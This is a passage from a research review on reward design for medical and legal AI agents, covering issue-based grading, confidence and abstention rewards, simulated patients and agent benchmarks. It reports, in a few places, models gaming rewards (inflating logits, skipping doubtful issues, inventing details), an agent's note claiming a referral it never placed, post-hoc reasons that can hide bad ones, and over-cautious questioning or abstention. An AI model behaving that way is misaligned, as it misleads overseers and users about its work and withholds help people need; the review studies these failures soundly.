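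A judge model then marks whether the policy's reasoning covers each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion. If there are N issues below the claim, the score out of 10 is

score = 5 if the order is right + (2/N) × issues covered + (3/N) × issues covered and decided correctly

In a simplified version of the insurance case, the court decides four issues. It finds that the death was sudden and fortuitous but resulted from illness, so it was not external and not insured. The table compares the LEGIT score with a reward of 10 for the right order and 0 otherwise.

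| Answer | Issues covered | Decided correctly | Order-only reward | LEGIT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses the claim after discussing all four issues | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Dismisses it because the death was not external and so not insured | 2 | 2 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Dismisses it without giving reasons | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Discusses all four issues, attributes the death to choking and orders payment | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3.5 |

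OpenAI's o3 made the choking mistake in the real case because a paramedic's report misled it. The order-only reward gives the first three answers the same score, while the LEGIT score ranks them sensibly. But a correct guess at the order, with no reasoning, still scores higher than a careful analysis with one mistake.

### How Korean lawyers checked the grading

Seven licensed lawyers, in two groups that did not confer, marked the same 44 answers, which involved 300 issues. Their scores agreed closely (0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa). Half of each score depends on the order, which is probably the easiest part to agree on, so agreement about the other issues may have been lower. The lawyers' agreement shows that the issues on the list they received are clear, but they were not asked whether the list was complete.

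Agreement between the lawyers and the stronger judge models, from OpenAI and Google, ranged from 0.62 to 0.74. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, reached only 0.20. When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it was usually too lenient and accepted a similar but legally different concept, much as the weak medical judge gave credit for related but different warnings. Splitting the task into issues still helped, because judge models agreed with one another more when they assessed individual issues than when they each read the whole judgment and gave a single score from 0 to 10.

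Trees made from judgments also contain issues that no adviser could foresee. Lee and colleagues inspected 306 issues from the training cases, which nobody had corrected by hand, and found that 5.2% were claims the court had rejected because there was no evidence for them. A sensible lawyer would see nothing in the facts to suggest these claims, but a policy loses credit for leaving them out.

### Rewarding the issues or only the order

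Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with GRPO using each reward. The untrained model scored 4.02 on the 300 test cases. The order-only reward raised the score to 4.31, and the LEGIT reward raised it to 4.77, close to the 4.82 scored by the untrained 27-billion-parameter model from the same family.

The comparison is biased towards the LEGIT reward because the test uses the same score. But the policy trained on the LEGIT reward also predicted the order correctly more often than the policy rewarded only for doing so. This is probably because the issue scores still separate better attempts from worse ones when a small model gets the order wrong every time. The result comes from one run with each reward, and the LEGIT run took 41.6 hours, compared with 18.6 for the other.

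Training with the LEGIT reward, half of which is for the order, improved correctness but lowered issue coverage. Lee and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to avoid subtle issues because mistakes about them spread to the larger issues above them.

The formula makes this plausible. In a case with seven issues, covering one and getting it wrong earns 2/7, or 0.29 points, while the right order earns 5. If discussing a doubtful issue lowers the chance of the right order by more than about six percentage points, the policy earns more by leaving it out. Leaving it out is acceptable in a forecast, but a client needs to hear about a doubtful issue because the other side may raise it. Increasing the reward for coverage is also risky, because T-Tech's agent invented details when it was rewarded only for coverage.

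Giving the model relevant law was better for coverage. Lee and colleagues added ten retrieved statutes or precedents to the prompt for each case, which raised the score by about 0.4 and improved all three of its parts. The simpler of their two search methods found only about 4% of the authorities the court had cited, so the benefit may come partly from prompting the model to reason like a lawyer.

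### Confidence gained from reasoning

LEGIT needs a reasoned judgment for every training case. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, use only the correct answer and take a second signal from the policy itself. They measure how strongly the policy favours its answer after writing out its reasoning, and how strongly it favours the same answer without any reasoning. The difference is the information gain:

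reward = correctness × σ(0.2 × gain)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a correct answer, a gain of 5 gives a reward of 0.73, a gain of zero gives 0.5, and a gain of −5 gives 0.27. A wrong answer gets no reward, regardless of the policy's confidence. The full reward also includes a term for the required format.

The gain measures how much the reasoning raises the policy's own confidence, not whether the reasoning is legally sound. Reasoning that gives the verdict in its first line makes the verdict very easy to predict, whether or not the law supports it. A policy could also earn more without becoming more confident, because Dai and colleagues calculate the gain from logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but if this happens only after the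 reasoning, the factor for a correct answer rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on five tasks in Chinese law with a 14-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Without information gain | With information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles of law | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Criminal charge | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| Length of sentence | 56.2 | 67.1 |
| Similar cases | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| Financial amounts | 79.8 | 79.4 |
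| Average | 70.5 | 73.5 |

Nearly three-quarters of the average improvement comes from predicting sentences. On the other four tasks, the mean gain is one point. To check the reasoning, Dai and colleagues gave it to a separate model and found that the model then assigned a higher probability to the correct answer. This is useful evidence that the reasoning carries information, but text that only stated the right answer would also pass this check. They did not report having lawyers grade the reasoning.

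### What a question is worth

Exam questions usually give all the relevant facts, whereas a patient may mention only a stomach ache. In *ProMed*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) made medical exam questions more like consultations by splitting each case into single facts and hiding some of them. At any point, the policy can ask the patient a question or answer the exam question. A language model with the full list of facts plays the patient. It replies from the list, or says "I don't know" if the list doesn't cover the question.

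After every reply, the policy summarizes its understanding of the case, and a checking model marks which facts the summary contains. Each question earns credit for the facts it adds to the summary. ProMed determines how much each fact is worth using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among team members.

It is used because facts often matter in combination. Suppose a patient has appendicitis, and the policy's probability of the right diagnosis depends on two findings as follows.

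| Facts known | Probability of the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Tenderness in the lower right abdomen | 0.2 |
| Raised white cell count | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.8 |

On its own, the white cell count seems worthless. Once the policy knows about the tenderness, however, the count raises the probability fourfold. The Shapley value averages a fact's contribution over every order in which the facts could arrive. ProMed uses natural logarithms of the probabilities, so the two values are

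tenderness = (ln 2 + ln 8) / 2 = 1.39

white cell count = (ln 4 + ln 1) / 2 = 0.69

Real cases have too many facts to try every order, so ProMed samples random orders. It also recalculates each fact's value during training, because that value depends on what the policy can already infer.

Suppose the list also includes the fact that the patient wears glasses, which never changes the probability and so has a value of 0. ProMed converts the values into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The exponentials are 4, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. A question about glasses therefore earns a quarter as much as one about tenderness. If the list included ten such facts, they would together have more than 60% of the total weight.

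Ordinary GRPO would give every token in a consultation the same advantage. ProMed divides the reward among the questions and the final answer:

reward for a question = β × its information gain + its share of the credit for a correct answer

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, split evenly between the answer and the questions, and β is 0.5. The policy asks about tenderness, then about blood tests, then about the patient's job, which adds nothing, and then gives the right diagnosis. The first question gets 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.62, the second gets 0.31, the third gets 0 and the answer gets 0.5. Training therefore discourages the useless question even though the diagnosis was correct.

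A sound question can also earn no credit if the exam case doesn't cover it. A careful doctor might ask about chest pain to rule out a dangerous condition, but if the case doesn't mention chest pain, the simulated patient says "I don't know". The values given to facts also depend on the known answer, so they favour facts that point towards it over facts that would matter if that answer were wrong.

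### Results of rewarding questions

The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MedQA (in English) and CMB (in Chinese). Ding and colleagues trained a separate policy for each test. Before training with rewards, they trained each policy to imitate consultations that a search procedure had selected for informative questions and correct answers.

| Method | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
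| Untrained, answers at once | 48.3 | 44.1 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Imitation of selected consultations | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| Imitation, then GRPO for correct answers | 54.6 | 51.4 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with question rewards | 55.6 | 59.3 |

Telling an untrained model to ask questions made it worse on MedQA, so asking well takes training. The reward for questions added 7.9 points on CMB over a reward for correct answers alone, but only 1.0 point on MedQA, which is within the margin of error.

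In ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, removing the imitation stage that prepares the policy lowered accuracy on MedQA to 35.6, below its level before any training. The Shapley weights mattered less, since replacing them with a count of new facts lowered accuracy by about one point on MedQA and by 2.8 points when the same MedQA-trained policy was tested on CMB.

Transfer to other cases was uneven. The policy trained on MedQA scored 45.5 on CMB, only one point above the untrained model, while the policy trained on CMB scored 57.5 on MedQA, higher than the policy trained on MedQA itself. The CMB policy also asked too many questions. On a general test that mixes clear and ambiguous questions, it correctly answered without asking for clarification on only 34% of the clear ones, down from 48% before training. Ding and colleagues call this a desirable kind of caution, but unnecessary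 questions take up a patient's time and may lead to unnecessary tests.

### Practising on simulated patients

ProMed scores facts from a fixed list. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter medical model whose final training stage scores the whole reply instead, against criteria written during the conversation. One cycle works like this:

1. The policy talks with a simulated patient based on a de-identified medical record.
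2. A program takes a slice of the conversation so far.
3. A second model reads the slice and writes weighted criteria for the next reply.
4. The policy writes several possible replies, and a judge scores each against the criteria.
5. A version of GRPO makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

Each simulated patient has a personality and a social background as well as an illness. A patient who is short of money may refuse an expensive treatment. One component plays the patient, another checks the replies against the patient's record, and a third decides when the conversation should end. The Baichuan team added these controls because small models playing patients contradicted their records, failed to end the conversation or volunteered information that nobody had asked for. The policy has no reason to learn to ask questions if patients volunteer everything.

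The criteria-writing model learned from examples that doctors had selected and weighted. In a test on 100 cases, its criteria matched the doctors' choices 92.7% of the time. But GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as a match if they belonged to the same dimension, such as the logic of the questioning, so a criterion about travel could perhaps match one about medication.

The team also tried to stop answers from growing with the list of criteria. Once the scores in a group are good enough, every answer outside the lowest-scoring fifth gets a bonus of 4 divided by the square root of its length in tokens, so a 400-token answer gets 0.2 and a 1,600-token answer gets 0.1. Answers became shorter while the HealthBench score kept rising. This is better than a flat length penalty, because a poor answer can't earn the bonus by being short.

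Baichuan-M2 scored 34.7 on HealthBench's hardest conversations in 2025, when the only other model above 32 was GPT-5, at 46.2. These scores compare finished models, so they can't show how much the simulated patients added to the earlier training, which used medical texts, imitation and single replies. HealthBench is also a poor test of whether a model can conduct a consultation, because it grades one reply to a conversation that is already written. The training also rewards only the next reply, so a question gets no credit if its value appears three turns later. The team plans to extend training to whole consultations.

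### How simulated patients differ from real ones

Ding and colleagues tested their MedQA policy with other models playing the patient, including GPT-5, and with simulated patients who had assigned personalities. Accuracy stayed between 55.6% and 59.1%, which suggests that the policy hadn't merely adapted to one simulator. But every version of the patient answered from the same list of facts. Real patients may forget things, misunderstand questions or hide information, and these tests can't show how the policy would perform when they do.

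*PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) compared four patient simulators designed for psychotherapy. Each simulator played the same 50 people, once with a competent therapist and once with one instructed to be dismissive and sometimes sarcastic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the simulated patients from 1 to 5 on whether they showed appropriate resistance, meaning they were not too forthcoming.

| Simulator | Resistance, competent therapist | Resistance, dismissive therapist | Tokens per reply, competent therapist |
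|---|---|---|---|
| PATIENT-Ψ | 2.44 | 2.88 | 86 |
| CARS | 3.70 | 3.74 | 26 |
| MindVoyager | 2.44 | 2.70 | 97 |
| Eeyore | 2.60 | 3.04 | 15 |

The same simulated patient gave replies more than six times as long in one simulator as in another. Of the four simulators, only CARS lets patients end the session, and its patients left the dismissive therapist after an average of 5.1 of the 15 turns. A policy trained with patients who can't leave has little chance to learn that being dismissive can make a patient end the consultation.

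The patient descriptions can also be inconsistent. In one generated profile, a woman copes by seeking support from friends, but also isolates herself and believes she must handle everything alone. This contradiction came from how a model filled in a form, though real people can be contradictory too.

These comparisons are between simulators, with no real patients included, and the ratings are doubtful. Sabour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judge models' ratings of realism agreed only weakly with experts' ratings, or even ran opposite to them, so they treat their own realism scores as illustrative. A high realism score from a model is therefore not enough to justify a developer's training on a simulator. Clinicians should compare the simulator's conversations with real ones, looking in particular at what patients leave out.

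### Checking what an agent did in a medical record

A program can check the actions an agent takes in a hospital's records. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real cases in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for written advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties, and eleven physicians reviewed them. The agent receives a copy of the patient's record, altered to protect privacy, and 14 tools for searching it, ordering tests and drugs, sending messages and writing notes. A task takes 27 tool calls on average.

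The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total, which cover finding the relevant data, reasoning, carrying out actions and writing the notes. There are three kinds of grader.

| Grader | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Looks in the record for what the agent created | A prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency |
| Program and model | Calculates a value from the record and compares it with the value a model finds in the agent's note | A score for the risk of stroke |
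| Judge | Marks reasoning and notes as pass, partial or fail | A treatment plan with reasons specific to the patient |

One case shows why checking the record matters. A 69-year-old woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, a hormone deficiency caused in her case by long-term drug treatment. Claude Opus 4.6 found the diagnosis of adrenal insufficiency in her record but decided she had the primary form, and recommended a drug that she didn't need and that could harm her. Its plan also included an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never ordered one. A judge that read only the plan could have given credit for the referral.

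Liu and colleagues analysed two models in detail, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and for both, this gap between the note and the record was the most common kind of failure in carrying out actions. Across all twelve models, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning and about 19% concerned actions. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt and 28% in all three attempts. These models date from spring 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

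The results are also a reason not to reward agents for the number of searches they make. Kimi K2.6 made 42 tool calls per task, as many as GPT-5.5, but completed only 17% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29% with 16 calls per task. T-Tech's bonus, which counted only relevant help sections, was more sensible.

PhysicianBench is a test, and its checkpoints would need some changes before they could be used as a reward. A program that checks for orders gives no credit for one the agent only implied, which a lenient judge might accept. But a check that looks only for the expected order still passes if the agent also orders ten unnecessary tests, so the reward would need a penalty for needless and harmful actions.

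### Legal agents and client files

The closest legal counterpart is the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), which Harvey released in May 2026 (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, *Introducing Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark*, 2026). Harvey sells AI tools to law firms, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure these tools. Each task gives the agent an instruction and a client's file, and the agent must produce work that a lawyer could review. According to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026), experts wrote more than 75,000 criteria for over 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas.

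*Parthenon Law* (2026) reports that a typical task has seven source documents and 57 criteria. In its tests, the strongest existing set-up met every criterion in only 11.8% of tasks. If the 57 criteria were independent, an agent that met each one about 96% of the time would do no better. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) also measures how often an agent meets every criterion, using 120 private tasks that developers can't train on.

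One part of LAB tests the use of records. *Recursa* (2026) describes it as a fictional law firm with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files, and 250 tasks that require searching all the files. Keyword searches are not enough, because the agent has to judge whether a document is complete, current and relevant. An agent that relies on a superseded draft of a contract may write a convincing but wrong memo.

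LAB relies on judges where PhysicianBench can often use programs, because an argument in a memo leaves no entry in a database. *VADE* (2026) grades legal and financial tasks with two judge models and uses a third to settle disagreements. Its results matched human reviewers on 96.7% of criteria across 60 answers. Even with agreement that high, a flawless piece of work with 57 criteria would pass them all only about 15% of the time if every error were a wrong rejection and errors were independent. In practice, judges also pass work they should reject, and errors probably cluster, so the effect should be smaller, but a reward that depends on passing every criterion would still be very sensitive to the judge's errors. Partial credit is safer for training, ideally with programs to check what they can, such as dates, sums and whether a quoted clause exists.

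*Legal Research Bench* (2026) also requires an answer to meet every criterion, and tests whether an agent can find and verify legal authority. The paper checked its judge against lawyers before scoring any models. For training through interaction, *LegalWorld* (2026) is closer to a simulated consultation. It takes an agent through a whole lawsuit, from the first client meeting to drafting and argument in court, and scores eight abilities along the way. GPT-5.2, Qwen3.5-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 scored between 0.62 and 0.67 out of 1 for spotting issues and between 0.53 and 0.58 for legal reasoning in court.

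### Reasons written after the decision

A policy may choose an answer first and then write reasons that fit it, in which case rewarding the reasons would improve the explanation without improving the decision. LEGIT's results can't rule this out. When a model decided the smaller issues correctly, it was also more likely to decide the larger issue above them correctly, and Lee and colleagues suggest that good reasoning causes good outcomes. But a model that chose its outcome first and then wrote matching conclusions about the smaller issues would produce the same pattern.

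The Legal∆ reward is a partial answer because it tests whether reasoning raises the policy's confidence in its answer. If that confidence was already high, reasoning can hardly raise it, and the gain is close to zero. A stricter test would change one step in the reasoning, for instance by replacing "the death was caused by illness" with "the death was caused by choking", and check whether the policy's order changes. If it doesn't, the order probably didn't depend on that step.

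Written reasons are also useful whether or not they caused the answer. A court must justify its order with reasons that others can examine, and a lawyer reviewing a memo can check whether its argument holds without knowing how the agent arrived at it. Rewarding reasoning can therefore be defended as a way to get better explanations, but those explanations aren't necessarily reliable evidence of what the policy will do on the next case. Training may even reduce their value as evidence, since a policy that loses reward for writing down a bad reason could learn to omit it and still act on it.

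Questions, searches and orders are less open to this objection because they are events that a log records. But the log can't show that the agent used what it found. In the adrenal case, Claude Opus 4.6 had retrieved the right entry and still made an error.

### Sound work that skips a required step

Experts often reach a good answer by different routes, and a reward for fixed steps may penalize all but one of them. LexReward's reasoning dimension, for example, compares an answer with a prescribed sequence whenever the task has one. Ding and colleagues tested how a fixed sequence affects medical questioning by instructing models to follow a standard interview order, which starts with symptoms and then covers past illnesses, social and family history, and a review of the body's systems.

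| Model and test | Accuracy, free questioning | Accuracy, fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, CMB | 44.5 | 43.3 |
| Untrained, MedQA | 40.1 | 47.1 |
| ProMed, CMB | 59.3 | 52.8 |
| ProMed, MedQA | 57.5 | 52.4 |

The fixed order helped the untrained model on MedQA but lowered the trained policy's accuracy by five to seven points. It therefore seems to help a weak policy but hinder one that has learned to choose its own questions. The experiment changed only the instructions after training, so a policy trained to follow the order from the start might do better. Exam accuracy also doesn't capture much of the purpose of a standard interview. For example, asking about allergies rarely changes the diagnosis but can prevent a dangerous prescription.

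The same problem arises in law, in the choice of which authority to cite. Lee and colleagues found at least 25 Supreme Court cases in their collection that stand for one rule about creditors' rights, but each judgment cites only one or two of them. Rewarding only citations that match the court's would mark most correct citations wrong, so the researchers left citations out of the score. They also told the lawyers to accept any legally equivalent argument, and the formula ignores the order in which an answer addresses the issues.

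A reward can require a result without prescribing how to reach it. If a patient's kidney function matters, a checkpoint can test whether the agent's dose is right for it and let the agent take the value from either a laboratory table or a recent letter. Requiring fixed steps is easier to justify when skipping them is dangerous even if the answer turns out to be right, as with asking about pregnancy before prescribing certain drugs or checking the limitation period before advising a client to wait.

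## Rewarding uncertainty, abstention and referral

A medical or legal agent sometimes does best to abstain, which means declining to answer or explaining that the information doesn't allow an answer. It may also do better to ask a question or refer the person to a doctor or lawyer. A policy learns to do these things only if they receive a higher reward than guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −k. If the policy has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

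p > k / (1 + k)

With k = 0, the threshold is 0, so any guess is at least as good as abstaining. With k = 1, the policy should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with k = 4, only if it is more than 80% likely.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most tests set k, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The paper proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in each question, so that the model doesn't have to guess how cautious to be. For example, the model could be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points.

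Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad. Ideally the penalty would match the likely harm, but harm depends on the problem and the user. This limitation matters more for drug doses than for the birthdays in their examples.

### A reward with three levels

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with GRPO and k = 1, so the reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If one of eight attempts at a question abstains, two are right and five are wrong, the average reward is −0.375, so the abstention scores above average and becomes more probable. If five are right and two are wrong, the average is +0.375 and the abstention becomes less probable. The policy doesn't have to estimate its own chance of being right, because the other attempts provide an estimate.

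For comparison, another policy received a reward of −1 in training for both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows results on CRAG, a general-knowledge test, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved documents.

| Training | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Imitation, with "I don't know" as the answer to questions the model always got wrong | 48.4 | 33.1 | 18.5 |
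| GRPO, −1 for abstaining | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, 0 for abstaining | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

Giving abstentions a reward of 0 instead of −1 reduced wrong answers by 20.1 points and correct answers by 3.7 points. This change is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good.

Training by imitation can make a model far too cautious. Without retrieved documents, a Qwen model trained this way abstained on 79% of questions across four tests, and its share of correct answers fell from 22.7% to 9.8%. When trained using GRPO with the three-level reward, the model answered 18.6% of questions correctly, with a similar share of wrong answers.

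### Rewards for stated confidence

A policy can also state how confident it is and leave the user to decide whether to rely on the answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward both the answer and the stated confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term penalizes confidence in wrong answers and doubt about correct ones. The last two columns show the average reward when the policy is right 50% or 90% of the time.

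| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right 50% of the time | Average if right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

In both cases, the policy earns more by stating its honest confidence. If it does so and is right with probability p, its average reward is p², so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, would not guarantee a higher reward for the likeliest answer. Under it, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average −0.19, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of zero, would earn 0.

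Since p² is never negative, this reward doesn't teach a policy to abstain. Developers have to apply the threshold afterwards, for instance by withholding answers with confidence below 0.8 if k = 4. This works only if the stated confidence can be trusted.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. The error was 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the confidence reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other tests, the error was 0.46 with the correctness reward and 0.21 with the confidence reward. An average gap of 21 points on unfamiliar questions is too large for a medical system to rely on a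 confidence threshold of 80%.

Later work has found that these rewards need careful design. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that changing the weight of the squared penalty traded accuracy against calibration, without consistently improving both. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), policies can exploit poorly designed confidence rewards, which reduces accuracy most on harder questions. *CARE* (2026) adds a confidence reward to GRPO for medical-image questions, which usually have one correct answer, and reports gains in accuracy and calibration.

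### Confidence when several answers are acceptable

For Marcus, the otherwise healthy man with a slow-growing prostate tumour, 55% of doctors might choose treatment and 45% monitoring, with nearly all accepting either. If the reward depends on whether the policy's advice matches one doctor's choice, the honest confidence in recommending treatment is 0.55, so with k = 4 the policy would withhold sound advice. If the reward depends on whether a doctor would accept the advice, the honest confidence is close to 1, but Marcus can't tell from that figure that he has a choice.

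A single number also mixes up kinds of uncertainty that call for different responses.

| Uncertainty about | Medical example | Legal example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Whether the patient has kidney disease | When the tenant received the notice | Ask, test or search the records |
| The law or guideline | Which edition of the opioid guidance applies | Whether a court would enforce a clause | Find the current rule or explain the competing readings |
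| What the person wants | Whether the patient could live with an untreated tumour | Whether the client would rather settle than go to court | Explain the options and ask |

The legal rubrics in PRBench include a category for handling uncertainty, which Akyürek and colleagues define as stating assumptions, asking follow-up questions or explaining how the law applies to different sets of facts. Such criteria seem more useful for advice than one overall confidence score. A stated probability is better suited to single claims that someone can check, such as a diagnosis or a filing deadline.

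### When the right legal authority is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models notice when none of the available authorities fits. Each of its 5,314 questions shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and asks which of five holdings (statements of what a court decided) the passage relies on. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer.

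Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those cases. They wrongly abstained in only 2% to 8% of the cases where the right holding was among the options. Demir also tested decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the cases without a right one but wrongly abstained in 26% of the cases with one.

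Jev's caution helped only a little, because abstaining is useful only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Jev made wrong citations on about 18% of all questions, compared with about 19% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best generative model. The gap was small because Jev chose the wrong holding more often when the right one was available. It also abstained needlessly on 18% of all questions, compared with 3% for Gemini.

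Accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model agreed cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% on a held-out set, but raised needless reviews by a lawyer from 3.0% to 12.7%. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong citation does more than about 1.1 times as much harm as a needless review. Demir knows of no measurement of this ratio in legal research, but it is probably much higher, because a wrong citation in a court filing can lead to sanctions.

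These tests used finished models, while Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) studied reward models in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They gave models 100 expert questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, with passages that either included or lacked the one needed to answer. If that passage was missing, the preferred response was to abstain. Training a reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses raised its accuracy at picking the preferred one only slightly, from 59.3% to 61.9%.

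Length caused the problem, because refusals are often shorter than the unsupported answers they should outscore, and a reward model can learn to score answers by length instead of evidence. After Franzone and colleagues made the lengths more similar and added examples from other fields, accuracy reached 84.9%. Language models supplied the labels, and no lawyer checked them. The researchers also did not test whether the reward model leads to better legal answers.

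### The unequal costs of referral

A referral can be wrong in two ways, and the costs are rarely equal. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as a needless visit, a triage reward could be −10 for a missed emergency, −1 for a needless referral and 0 otherwise. The policy should then refer a patient whenever

probability of an emergency > 1 / (1 + 10)

or about 9%. The same reasoning applies in law. If a consultation costs £300 and could save a claim worth £20,000 from a missed deadline, it is worth paying for when the chance that it saves the claim exceeds 1.5%.

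Ordinary GRPO would remove the ten-to-one ratio between the penalties for missing an emergency and referring a minor case. If half the attempts in each group refer the patient, the rewards in an emergency are 0 for referring and −10 for not referring, and in a minor case they are −1 and 0. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. A policy that can't tell the two kinds of patient apart would then learn to refer them only if more than half were emergencies. Without the division, the advantages are ±5 in the emergency and ±0.5 in the minor case, which preserves the ratio.

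Models already make this trade-off, usually without anyone having chosen it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on clinician-written cases. The tool advised emergency care in only 48% of the clear emergencies. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly et al., 2026) reanalysed the cases and put the tool's false alarm rate at about 10%. Other models caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies, with false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases.

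Yamin and colleagues asked models separately for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. Even GPT-5-mini, the model that ChatGPT Health reportedly used, was good at ranking cases by urgency, which suggests that much of the problem is its threshold for referral. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing needless referrals. Not every model followed such instructions closely, and the researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT Health exactly.

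The test may also have made the tool look worse than it is. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test forced a choice among four letters and prevented the clarifying questions a chatbot might normally ask.

The right cost ratio also varies. Yamin and colleagues point out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different ratios. During training, developers could vary the ratio and state it in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues suggest for confidence thresholds.

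### Disclaimers and the right referral

A rubric can reward caution without rewarding a useful referral. *RubRIX* (2026), a set of questions for grading advice to caregivers, includes one on whether a response fails to acknowledge the limits of AI and another on whether it fails to defer to health professionals. A response could satisfy a judge on both with one stock sentence. *NodeSyn* (2026) has a separate category for responses that contain a disclaimer but give instructions anyway, such as "I'm an AI, not a doctor" followed by recommendations for specific drug doses.

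Suppose the patient on warfarin has taken ibuprofen for three days and now has black stools, which can be a sign of internal bleeding.

| Reply | Criterion: includes a disclaimer | Criterion: sends the patient to emergency care now |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is not a doctor and advises consulting a professional | 1 | 0 |
| Says it is not a doctor and suggests mentioning the stools at the next appointment | 1 | 0 |
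| Says black stools may mean bleeding and tells the patient to go to an emergency department now | 0 | 1 |

GRPO would make the only safe reply less probable under the disclaimer criterion and more probable under the referral criterion. The referral criterion takes more work because someone has to decide for each case where the patient should go and how soon. It should also require the referral advice to come early, since it can be hard to find in a long answer.

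*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) is a useful model for such criteria because it records whom a chatbot refers the user to, whether it names a specific service, and how urgently it recommends going. *TeleMedBench* (2026) marks down unnecessary referrals, where the advice is to go to hospital although the patient is already receiving treatment in an emergency department. A legal rubric could similarly require an answer to name the court's deadline and the kind of lawyer needed, and give no credit for "seek legal advice" alone.

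### Asking before answering or abstaining

If a fact is missing, asking for it may be better than either answering or abstaining. Suppose k = 4 and the policy has a 60% chance of being right. Answering now earns 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = −1 on average, and abstaining earns 0. One question, with a cost of 0.1 for the person's time, might settle the matter. Half the time, the reply raises the chance of being right to 95%, and answering then earns 0.75. Otherwise the chance falls to 25% and the policy abstains. Asking is therefore worth

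0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.275

Asking is the best of the three options here, but a reward based on single replies would not reflect this unless it gave separate credit for the question. The downside of asking depends on the case. A question about the date on a court notice takes a few seconds, but the agent should tell someone with crushing chest pain that they need an ambulance before it asks anything else.

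### What too much caution costs

Giving abstention a reward of 0 assumes that the person is no better or worse off afterwards. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that when a declined case passes to someone else, the result of the whole system is what matters. If a is the value of what happens after the agent abstains, the threshold for answering becomes

p > (k + a) / (1 + k)

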